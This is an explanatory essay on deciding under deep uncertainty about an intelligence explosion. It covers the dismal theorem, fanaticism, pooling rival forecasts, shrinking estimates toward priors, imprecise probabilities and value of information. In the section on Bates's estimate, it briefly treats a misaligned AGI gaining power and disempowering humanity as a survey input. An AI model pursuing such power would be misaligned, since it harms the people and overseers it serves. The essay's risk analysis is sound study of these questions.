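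4. **No floor under utility.** An extra unit of consumption becomes worth more and more as consumption approaches zero. At a risk aversion, γ, of 2, utility itself also falls without limit.

With ten observations and k = 1, a shortfall of six estimated standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Under a bell curve with a known standard deviation, it would be 1 in a billion. More data narrow this gap, but it always remains at the extremes.

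Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. The value of an extra unit is e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls, while the probability shrinks only as a power of y. The growth in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. People should therefore be willing to give up an unlimited amount now for one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

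However, the infinity comes from extremely bad outcomes. With ten observations, γ = 2 and a small estimated spread, the product of value and probability shrinks as consumption falls, until consumption reaches about 0.4% of its expected level. Below that level, where hardly anyone could be alive, the product grows without limit.

Weitzman therefore adds a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies, and links it to the value of survival, V. V is the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own end. At γ = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is now finite, but the theorem in its final form is that this value rises without limit as V rises, however much data there is.

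The same utility function gives a simple formula for what society should pay to remove a catastrophe of probability q:

share of consumption = qV/(1 + qV)

Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If the value of survival, V, is 1,000, society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid that risk. If V is 100, which is roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, it would give up 33%. Jones's utility function at γ = 2 is the same function with V at 6, because he values a year of life rather than a whole life, and society would then give up 3% of consumption every year. The probability is 0.5% in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from V.

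### Nordhaus's objections

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and fail in many uncertain situations. A fuller version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), distinguishes three kinds of problem. Under tail irrelevance, extreme events make little difference to a decision. Under weak tail dominance, they matter a great deal, but the answer converges as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events, whereas under strong tail dominance it never converges.

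His example is a rule about how far to build from an earthquake fault. A planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year might require 100 metres, then lower the cut-off to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the required distance stays near 100 metres, the tail is irrelevant. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, no cut-off gives the right distance, and this is the only case the dismal theorem describes.

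A heavy tail is not enough to produce it. Nordhaus gives a simple version in which the density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail. Utility is proportional to −c^(1−γ), and expected utility is finite when

k + 2 − γ > 0

With k at 1.5 and γ at 2.5, the left side is 1 and expected utility is finite. With k at 1 and γ at 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and expected utility is infinitely negative. Whether expected utility is finite therefore depends on both how heavy the tail is and how steep utility is. It also matters whether the heavy tail is in consumption or in its logarithm. Weitzman's model puts it in the logarithm, which makes the distribution of consumption far more extreme.

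Nordhaus finds unbounded utility unrealistic. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With unbounded utility, society should pay however small the probability of impact, even 10^(−1,000,000). He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as people put a finite value on reducing their own risk of death.

He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. Expected loss can be infinite even when the best policy is well defined. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss.

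He found that past collapses in consumption don't have a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply. But that record is weak evidence about an unprecedented technology. Judging its risk from disasters that societies survived is a clear example of what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

Weitzman had already answered the first version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared less about the infinity than about how much the result depends on assumptions that nobody can check. A law of physics might limit the temperature, but the loss of welfare would still be limited only by some very large number, such as the value of civilisation. Weitzman replied that if Nordhaus objected to a standard utility function because it gave extreme results, that only showed how fragile Nordhaus's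 own results were, since Nordhaus's models used the same function.

Nordhaus shows that the infinity depends on an implausible assumption about utility, and that an infinite loss need not determine what we should do. But his remedy requires a number for how bad the worst outcome is, and Weitzman shows that the answer may depend mostly on that number.

### What carries over to an intelligence explosion

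The ceiling has much the same structure as Weitzman's model. Its range is unknown, there are few data, and the gain is an exponential function of it. A heavy tail on the number of orders of magnitude therefore makes the mean gain infinite, just as a heavy tail on the logarithm of consumption makes the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. But the extreme outcomes here are gains, which barely affect expected utility when γ is above 1, even though extreme losses dominate it under the same utility function.

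The theorem applies less directly to the risk of catastrophe. If the loss from extinction is finite, as it is in Jones's models, the expected loss is finite too, whatever the probability of extinction. An infinite expected loss would require either that there be no limit on how much worse than extinction an outcome could be, or that the future have infinite value.

Weitzman's warning about cut-offs applies fully here. Truncating a distribution replaces an infinite expectation with a large finite one that depends on where the analyst cuts, as happened when the ceiling's range ended at 17 instead of 16. He makes one exception, for cases where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage.

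Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among the catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, but he finds climate change more worrying. He reasons that people have a good record of past asteroid collisions, and that evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations without producing a plant that overruns the world. By the same reasoning, an intelligence explosion looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because nobody has observed one and no settled theory limits its effects.

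### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Even if every expectation is finite, expected-value reasoning can lead to conclusions that many people find absurd. Suppose one project will certainly save a million lives, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰. The second saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many. If the stakes have no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to give the gamble a higher expected value than the certain good. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

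It is especially troublesome when both numbers are speculative. Nobody can use evidence to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵, yet the smaller figure would make the first project better by a factor of ten.

One response is to put an upper limit on utility. If no outcome counts for more than 10 billion lives, the one-in-a-trillion gamble is worth at most a hundredth of a life. But all outcomes above the limit then count the same, so saving 6 billion people for certain would be better than a 50% chance of saving any number, even 10²⁰. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and no observation can show whether it should be 10 billion or 10 trillion. If the limit applies to all the good in the world, rather than to the difference an action makes, the value of saving a life could depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies.

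Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. People do this constantly in daily life, and regulators sometimes do it formally. But small risks add up. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million will ignore a daily risk of one in two million, which comes to almost 1% over fifty years. The rule also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities, since any danger falls below the threshold if split into enough scenarios. Weitzman objects that being unsure how small a probability is doesn't justify setting it to zero. In his model, greater uncertainty about the tail makes the tail more important.

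The remaining option is to accept the result and take the gamble. This keeps the theory simple and avoids arbitrary limits, but it gives the most influence to the possibilities with the least evidence. Someone who follows it consistently would spend the $10 trillion on the asteroid, however small the probability, if extinction were infinitely bad. The theory also gives no answer when building a technology and forgoing it both carry some chance of an unlimited loss, because both expected losses are then infinite and can't be compared. Weitzman asks whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admits that he doesn't know the full answer.

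Bounding utility seems the least damaging of the three for policy work, provided the analyst reports the result for several limits. Nordhaus's earthquake procedure is a useful check. If including progressively rarer outcomes doesn't change the decision, the analyst doesn't need to settle the philosophical question first.

### How small the probabilities are

Most of the probabilities used in reasoning about an intelligence explosion are far from tiny. The chance of acceleration is 74% under the log-normal prior, 13% on the chess data and 0.3% after one of the most pessimistic corrections for fixed computing power. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest prior for human extinction, 0.01%, is about fifty times the chance of a once-in-100-million-years asteroid impact over two centuries.

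Assuming that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs brings the probability close to zero. But the overall probability stays tiny only if one is almost certain of that assumption, because putting even a 1% weight on the model that gives 74% makes the total at least 0.7%.

With probabilities of this size, the case for reducing the risk can rest on people now alive, without counting vast numbers of future people. A policy that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, at $125,000 each. Whether a policy can achieve such a reduction is a hard but ordinary empirical question.

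The size of the stakes can even be irrelevant to the decision. The policy in the earlier example was worthwhile if r had more than about a 22% chance of exceeding 1. That threshold is the same whether extinction would mean the loss of 8 billion lives or 10²⁰, because the policy's benefit and its side effects are both changes in the probability of extinction. Vast stakes can change the decision only when the policy's downside is something else, such as money or a delay in medical progress.

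Tiny probabilities also arise when one person asks what difference they can make. A donor who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. A rule that ignores chances below one in a million would value that contribution at zero, although ten million such donors would together lower the risk by a full percentage point. Expected value is therefore a better guide for the donor than this rule. But if the donor also counts 10²⁰ possible future people, the same one-in-a-billion chance is worth 100 billion lives, and almost any ordinary use of the money looks negligible in comparison. That conclusion does depend on accepting tiny probabilities of vast stakes.

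## Combining rival priors, or declining to choose one

Suppose two analysts use the same log-normal curve for r but disagree about whether AI labour can replace computing power in research. The first thinks it can and puts the chance of acceleration at 74%. The second thinks research needs both, gives computing power a two-thirds weight, and gets 0.3%. A government is considering the policy from the earlier example, which halves the extra risk from acceleration but adds one percentage point of risk through side effects. The policy is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above about 22%, so the first analyst recommends it and the second rejects it.

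If the government can't tell which analyst is right, it might average their answers. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 37%, which favours the policy. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 8.5%, which counts against it. The government therefore still has to choose a method, even if it averages.

### An estimate of 1.6%

The same choice of average changed a published estimate of AI risk about sixfold. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in 2022 for a contest inviting challenges to a funder's views on AI. The essay estimates the risk that an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming somebody builds AGI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, awarded it a third prize of $25,000, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

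Bates adapted six steps from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. All six must happen for the catastrophe to occur. In a survey, 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives exist to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
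| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%, fairly close to 23.2%, the average of respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk. But respondents disagreed widely on some steps, which the averages don't show. To account for this, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when many estimates imply they should be common. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, then multiplies the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the results (calculated from odds) was 1.6%, and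 just over half of the results were below 3%.

The typical result is low because a single low answer makes the product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% can't raise that.

Critics accepted the arithmetic but objected to using 1.6% as the probability for a bet. Suppose you win a prize only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and you think both are equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and you should act as if it were 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is then worth $5 on average:

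0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%, at which the same bet appears to lose $11 on average. Refusing the bet on that basis would be a mistake, because over a hundred such bets, each with a new pair of coins, a player would win about 25 times and finish about $500 ahead.

The arithmetic mean of the essay's 5,000 results is 9.65%. Sampling the answers did not lower this figure, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. It differs from 18.7% only because the survey table uses geometric means of odds, which answers very close to 100% can raise a lot.

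Assuming independence also has a large effect. If one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the average falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include answers from both. Such mixtures may not represent a view anyone could reasonably hold, since someone who is wrong about one step has probably misjudged related steps too.

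The essay's author checked this in the discussion that followed by keeping each respondent's six answers together. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to about 17.3%, while the geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. If the survey is trustworthy, the right probability for an expected-value calculation is therefore nearer 17% than 1.6%. The 1.6% also depends heavily on extreme answers, since removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step raised it to about 7%.

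The low typical result also depends on treating catastrophe as a single chain of steps. If several separate routes led to catastrophe, humanity would have to avoid them all. The probability of safety would then be a product of uncertain probabilities, and the same sampling method could produce mostly high risks.

The author replied that any single average loses information and that the distribution was the main point. The essay's argument about the distribution holds up better. About 7.6% of the simulated risks are above 35%, and these contribute at least 2.7 of the 9.65 percentage points of average risk. The half of the results below 3% contributes at most 1.5 points. Most of the expected risk therefore comes from a minority of possible worlds, and a plan designed for a 10% risk may suit very few of them.

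Bates concludes that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and prepare separate plans for each case. But the spread of survey answers measures disagreement between people, and may be a poor guide to how risk varies between possible worlds. Splitting a probability into cases also doesn't change a decision by itself. A 10% risk could be a 50% chance of a 19% risk and a 50% chance of a 1% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. The split matters if someone can learn which case is true before acting, or if a policy works better in one case than in the other.

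### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Statisticians call the two methods linear and logarithmic pooling. For experts with probabilities pᵢ and weights wᵢ that add up to 1, they are

linear pool = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

odds in the logarithmic pool = Π (pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^wᵢ

where Π means multiplying the terms together. The second formula uses odds because geometric means of probabilities can contradict each other. If one expert gives a coin a 1% chance of heads and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails. Odds give 50% for each.

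*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears from one expert that an event has a 10% chance and from another that it has a 1% chance, and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities (linear pooling) gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds (logarithmic pooling) gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give 5.5%.

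Supporters of logarithmic pooling point out that it gives the same answer whether experts combine their views before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose both experts see evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. With linear pooling, combining first and then updating gives 36.8%. Updating first gives the two experts 52.6% and 9.2%, which average 30.9%. Logarithmic pooling gives 25% in either order.

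But the discrepancy in the linear case comes from leaving the weights unchanged. The evidence was more likely on the first expert's view, so it should also increase our trust in that expert. Bayes's rule raises the first expert's weight from 50% to 64%, and the weighted average of the updated probabilities is then 36.8%, the same as before. Order doesn't matter for linear pooling either, if we also update the weights on the evidence.

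The record of actual forecasts favours averaging odds. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods using answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median on the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. A later comparison used 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and a lower score is better:

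| How forecasts were weighted | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts equally | 0.138 | 0.130 |
| Recent forecasts more heavily | 0.122 | 0.116 |

Choosing better weights improved the score about twice as much as choosing a better pool. These results come from questions on which forecasters had many chances to learn how accurate they were, so the results don't show which pool works best for a one-off event on which the experts use incompatible models.

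Sometimes neither pooling method gives the right answer. If two people each start at even odds and see independent evidence that favours an event by three to one, both will estimate 75%, and either method of averaging gives 75% too. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds of nine to one, or 90%. Satopää and colleagues got their best results by pushing the pooled odds further from even, which partly corrects for this. But two analysts who both rely on Ho and Whitfill's data share that evidence, so pushing their average further from even would count it twice.

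Like Freitas-Groff's averages, logarithmic pooling gives great influence to any expert who states an extreme probability. That is useful if the expert knows something decisive, but dangerous if the expert is overconfident. An expert who assigns a probability of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the others think.

Logarithmic pooling is a reasonable default for combining the forecasts of people who have considered one another's arguments and hold different evidence. Linear pooling is better when at most one of the rival models can be right. The government's two analysts disagree about whether AI labour can replace computation, so the government should use the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 37%, and adopt the policy, unless it has reason to trust the second analyst considerably more. Weighting them equally is a judgement too, and the policy stops being worthwhile if the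 first analyst's weight falls below about 30%.

### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

An analyst may also distrust an estimate because its inputs are uncertain. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people shouldn't take explicit expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones, but should combine each with a prior for how good similar projects usually are. The rougher the estimate, the closer the combined estimate should stay to the prior.

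If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, Bayes's rule gives

adjusted estimate = m + w × (x − m), with w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here m is the mean of the prior, s its standard deviation, x the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. The weight w is near 1 for a precise estimate and near 0 for a very rough one. The table applies the formula to three invented policies. Under the prior, a policy of this kind removes 0.1 percentage points of risk on average. The last two columns show the adjusted estimate when s is 0.5 points and when it is 2 points.

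| Estimated reduction in risk | Error | Adjusted, narrow prior | Adjusted, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.25 points | 0.82 points | 0.99 points |
| 2.5 points | 2 points | 0.24 points | 1.30 points |
| 25 points | 20 points | 0.12 points | 0.35 points |

With either prior, the third policy ranks below the second, although its estimated benefit is ten times as large, because the estimate's extra error outweighs its extra size. This is how Karnofsky's argument limits the influence of speculative projects with enormous claimed benefits.

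A related problem arises even without a prior view about the projects. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimiser's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to be disappointed, because an option is more likely to come first if its error is favourable. Suppose ten policies each remove one point of risk, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.5 points, or 2.5 times the true value.

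Adjusting all the estimates towards a correct prior removes this bias. Warnings need the same care. If ten researchers estimate the danger of an explosion and only the most alarming estimate becomes well known, that estimate will probably be too high.

These corrections work only if the prior is sound. The first policy in the table is the best choice with the narrow prior, but the second is better with the wide one. We have to judge whether policies for an unprecedented technology usually have similar or very different effects, and few past cases are close enough to settle it. Assuming a bell curve also matters, because a prior with a heavier tail leaves more room for exceptional projects and so reduces very high estimates by less.

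Adjusting an estimate towards a prior can raise it as well as lower it. The worked example with invented risks gave an expected risk of 8.4%. Freitas-Groff's reference-class priors for AI extinction run from 0.01% to about 17%. If we treat these as rough baselines for the same event and move the 8.4% halfway towards each end of the range, in log odds, we get 0.3% with the lowest prior and 12% with the highest. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but it doesn't establish which prior to use, so people who disagree about the risk can still disagree about the baseline.

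### Deciding with a set of priors

Some philosophers and economists think that an analyst with such weak evidence shouldn't settle on one prior. Using imprecise probabilities, the analyst instead keeps a set of priors and reports the range they give, such as a chance of acceleration between 0.3% and 74%. If one policy is better under every prior in the set, the analyst can recommend it without choosing among them. Otherwise, the analyst needs a further decision rule to replace the single expected value.

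Maximin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from a set of axioms in 1989, compares policies by their worst expected result under any prior in the set. Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret under a given prior is the gap between its result and the best result available under that prior.

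The table applies both rules to a version of the government's policy whose side effects add two points of risk instead of one. As before, the invented risk is 1% if progress fades and 10% if it accelerates, and the policy halves the nine-point difference.

| Prior (chance of acceleration) | Risk without policy | Risk with policy | Regret without policy | Regret with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
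| Fixed computation (0.3%) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Computer chess (13%) | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0 | 1.4 points |
| Computer vision (74%) | 7.7% | 6.3% | 1.3 points | 0 |
| Worst case | 7.7% | 6.3% | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Average with equal weights | 3.6% | 4.3% | | |

Under maximin, the policy is the better choice because its worst expected risk is 6.3%, compared with 7.7% without it. Under minimax regret, it is better to do without the policy, because the largest possible regret is then 1.3 points rather than 2.0. Averaging with equal weights leads to the same choice as minimax regret, since the average chance of acceleration is 29% and the policy is worthwhile only above 44%.

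Maximin ignores every prior except the worst one for each policy, so it can favor a policy that loses a lot under plausible priors to gain a little under an implausible one. An analyst who leaves out the most pessimistic priors to prevent this is judging which priors are credible. Minimax regret depends on the same judgement. Adding the language-model prior, which gives a 97% chance of acceleration, raises the largest regret without the policy to 2.4 points, and the rule switches to recommending the policy.

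Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the recommendation of minimax regret. Suppose a drastic ban would lead to a 5% risk under the computer-vision prior but a 9% risk under the other two. The ban's largest regret would be 8 points, too high for minimax regret to recommend it. But including the ban raises the regret of having no policy to 2.7 points under the computer-vision prior, so the government's policy now has the smallest maximum regret. It seems odd that adding a bad option should change which of the other two is recommended.

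Some people avoid these rules and recommend a policy only when every prior in the set supports it. This approach often gives no recommendation, as in the table, where the priors disagree. Doing nothing may then become the default, even though it carries a 7.7% risk under one of the priors.

Imprecise probabilities can also lead someone to refuse a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection in 2010 with a pair of bets. One bet pays $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone who thinks the event's chance is anywhere from 10% to 90%, and who judges each bet separately by its worst expected result, will calculate an expected loss of $7.50 for each and refuse both. Planning the two decisions together avoids the mistake, but governments often decide on related policies years apart.

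A set of priors can also make learning impossible. Suppose the set includes every probability of acceleration strictly between 0 and 1, and new evidence multiplies the odds by 100. A prior of 50% rises to about 99%, but a prior of one in a billion rises only to about one in ten million. For any finite amount of evidence, some prior in the set is low enough that its posterior stays near zero, so the range never narrows.

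Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a coin is fair, and a separate claim has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being true. Someone who saw the coin land says only that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. This changes the probability of heads from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%, an effect statisticians call dilation. Defenders of imprecise probabilities say the wider range correctly reflects how little anyone knows about the claim, but dilation means that a decision-maker might pay to avoid information.

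The statistician Peter Walley proposed a smaller set of priors that makes learning from repeated trials possible. If an event has happened k times in n trials, its estimated chance ranges from k/(n + c) to (k + c)/(n + c), where c controls how slowly the range narrows. With c at 2, the range is 0 to 100% before any trials, and 25% to 42% after three successes in ten. But somebody has to choose c, and there is no series of trials for an intelligence explosion.

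Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, uses a range of assumptions to improve the policies themselves. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it performs badly, revise it to do better there, and then test it again. The approach suits decisions that people can adjust later.

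The analysts would find that the policy with larger side effects does badly when acceleration is unlikely, so they might design a version that takes full effect only after progress visibly speeds up. Suppose this version adds half a percentage point of risk through side effects and removes a quarter of the extra risk from acceleration. Its expected risk is 1.5% under the fixed-computation prior, 2.4% under the chess prior and 6.5% under the computer-vision prior. Its worst-case risk is only slightly higher than the original policy's, its largest regret is half a percentage point, and its average risk is the lowest of the three options.

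This result depends on how early people could detect the change and how quickly they could act, because a very fast explosion might leave too little time. Analysts also have to choose which assumptions to simulate and what counts as bad performance. If they include enough extreme cases, every policy will fail in some of them. They must then decide how much those failures matter, which takes much of the same judgement as choosing a prior. Robust decision making is still the most useful of these approaches when a better policy is available, since it can make the choice of prior matter less.

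### Detailed models of rough guesses

Any of these methods can make a guess look more reliable than it is. In an exchange about Davidson and Houlden's paper on their simulation for Forethought, a reader's main complaint was that the paper contained far more statistics and formality than its evidence could support.

The reader's main example was the ceiling, for which the paper's upper estimates included a 300-fold gain from better data and a 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm. The reader asked why such figures couldn't be three thousand or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain them. The estimate of the initial speed-up also relied partly on guesses from five AI researchers. The reader worried that people would see a long paper with a simulation and assume that strong evidence supported the forecast.

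Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it examined each input from several angles. He agreed that the estimate for further fundamental improvements was especially weak. He also thought the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulation's range, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. But he didn't accept that the paper contained no evidence about the ceiling. It compared current AI with human learning, for example, and noted that ten orders of magnitude would be a very large gain by historical standards.

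Davidson also defended using explicit numbers, arguing that a written model makes the assumptions visible, shows what they imply together, and lets others substitute their own. Another reader answered that a result is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so an informal guess would be more honest. Davidson said he wasn't claiming high precision and that the model had no complicated interactions that would magnify small errors. But he agreed to remove "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast, and to add warnings about how much the paper relied on guesswork.

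The objection is stronger for some results than for others. The 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year depends mostly on the initial speed-up, but the 20% chance of at least ten years depends heavily on the range chosen for the ceiling. An informal guess about the fastest explosions would also assume something about the ceiling, but readers would find it harder to see that assumption or test a different one.

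## What evidence would move the prior

Averaging rival priors is a way to decide without new evidence. The value of new evidence depends on how precise it is, which quantity it measures and whether it arrives in time to affect the decision.

### One measurement, two priors

Suppose two analysts both use a log-normal distribution for r. One relies on computer-vision data, which give a median of 1.23, a standard deviation of 0.32 in ln r, and a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. The other relies on computer-chess data, which give a median of 0.83, a standard deviation of 0.18 in ln r, and a 15% chance that it does. A hypothetical new measurement then puts r at 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in ln r (an error of about 20%).

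The formula behind Karnofsky's adjustment applies here to ln r. It weights each value by its precision, 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, which is 25 for the measurement, 9.6 for the vision prior and 30.6 for the chess prior. The new centres for ln r are

vision: (9.6 × 0.21 + 25 × 0.18)/(9.6 + 25) = 0.19

chess: (30.6 × (−0.19) + 25 × 0.18)/(30.6 + 25) = −0.02

The analysts' medians for r are now 1.21 and 0.98, and they put the chance that r exceeds 1 at 87% and 44%. They still differ by 43 percentage points, but both now support the policy from the earlier examples, because it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 22%. Before, only the vision analyst supported it.

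The table shows how the two answers converge as the error shrinks, for measured values of 1.2 and 1.0.

| Error of the measurement | Vision, measured 1.2 | Chess, measured 1.2 | Vision, measured 1.0 | Chess, measured 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 74% | 15% | 74% | 15% |
| 20% | 87% | 44% | 63% | 22% |
| 10% | 97% | 86% | 58% | 31% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 54% | 39% |

If the measured value of r is 1.2, the analysts are within four points of each other when the error is 8%, and the choice of prior no longer matters when it is 5%. If the measured value is exactly 1, they are still 15 points apart at an error of 5%, and the error must fall to about 1.6% before they are within five points. The closer r is to the threshold, the more precise the measurement must be before the prior stops mattering.

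In the estimate of r itself, the prior gets only a tenth of the weight if the measurement's error is a third of the prior's standard deviation. That is an error of about 11% for the vision prior and 6% for the chess prior. Existing estimates have much larger errors, about 18% for chess and 33% for language models.

Averaging sixteen measurements, each with an error of 20%, would reduce the error to 5%, but only if their errors were independent. If they all shared an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 15%, the combined error could never fall below 15%. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models fell from 1.89 to 0.96 when they measured research effort by OpenAI's inputs instead of published papers, and more data of either kind wouldn't settle which measure is right.

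### When a measurement is worth paying for

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a result before choosing. If no possible result would change the decision, the value is zero, even if the measurement greatly reduces uncertainty.

The policy in the earlier example removes 4.5 × P(r > 1) points of risk and adds one point through side effects. The chess analyst would reject it before the measurement, but would adopt it if the measured value were above about 1.0, which has a 24% chance under the chess prior. Seeing the measurement before deciding lowers the expected risk by about 0.21 points. Learning for certain whether r exceeds 1 would lower it by 0.53 points.

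The vision analyst would adopt the policy now and drop it only if the measured value were below 0.77, which has an 11% chance under the vision prior, so the same measurement is worth only 0.06 points to this analyst. The analyst expects the policy to lower risk by 2.3 points, and waiting for the measurement would lose that benefit if an explosion began before the result arrived. If the chance of that is more than about 2.5%, adopting the policy at once is better than waiting. Adopting it now and dropping it later if the evidence changes is better still, provided the policy is easy to reverse.

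Information has value for a decision only if it could change that decision, however much variance it removes. Tadepalli writes that better data on efficiency progress have the highest value of information, because learning the rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. But that figure is a Sobol index, which doesn't take any decision into account. If the policy's side effects added five points of risk, it would not be worth adopting at any rate of efficiency progress, because it can never reduce risk by more than 4.5 points. If it had no side effects, it would be worth adopting whatever the rate. In both cases, learning the rate would remove 45% of the variance but have no value, because the decision would stay the same.

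If the policy's side effects amount to one point, the measurement does have value. No explosion occurs in the fifth of Tadepalli's draws with the slowest efficiency growth, so learning that growth was that slow would avoid a useless policy. That alone is worth 0.2 points to someone who treats the draws as beliefs.

A useful result can increase the variance. When the chess analyst's probability rises from 15% to 44%, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome nearly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.25, because 44% is closer to even odds. The analyst is now less sure whether progress would accelerate, but has a better basis for the decision.

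### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Once AI did all the research, the pace of progress would itself be evidence about r. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer has to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Under steady growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under acceleration, each improvement raises the logarithm of that rate by

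ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h)

where h is the size of an improvement as a proportion of current software quality. With λ − β at 0.39, improvements that each double quality have an ℓ of 0.27, so each one arrives on average 1.31 times as fast as the one before.

The first few waiting times say little, because the rate has hardly changed. By the time n improvements have arrived, the logarithm of the rate has risen by nℓ, and the evidence builds up as the square of that rise, added over all n waiting times. The usual measure of how strongly a record favours one hypothesis over another is the log-likelihood ratio. For small ℓ, its average is about ℓ²n³/6 if progress is accelerating and minus that amount if growth is steady, and its variance is about ℓ²n³/3 in both cases. The two cases are distinguishable when the average is z standard deviations from zero, where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of each kind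 of error. This requires ℓ²n³/12 = z², or

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

The next table compares this approximation with the exact numbers that Li and colleagues computed. They give no exact number for improvements of 5%, so the times in that row use the approximation.

| Size of each improvement | Approximate number needed | Exact number needed | Average months until detection | Average months left |
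|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 45 | not given | about 10 | about 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 8 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |

The approximation is good for small improvements but slightly too low for large ones. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine of them, and by the ninth, 17.3 of the 19.0 months to the model's explosion have passed. The remaining time then has a 90% chance of being between 0.85 and 2.8 months. If improvements are small, most of the time to the explosion can still remain. Li and colleagues note that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in data, so nobody can say which row applies.

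All these numbers favour the observer. The test assumes that:

- the observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived
- the observer knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would raise it
- any acceleration began with the first improvement on record, so there is no unknown starting date to find
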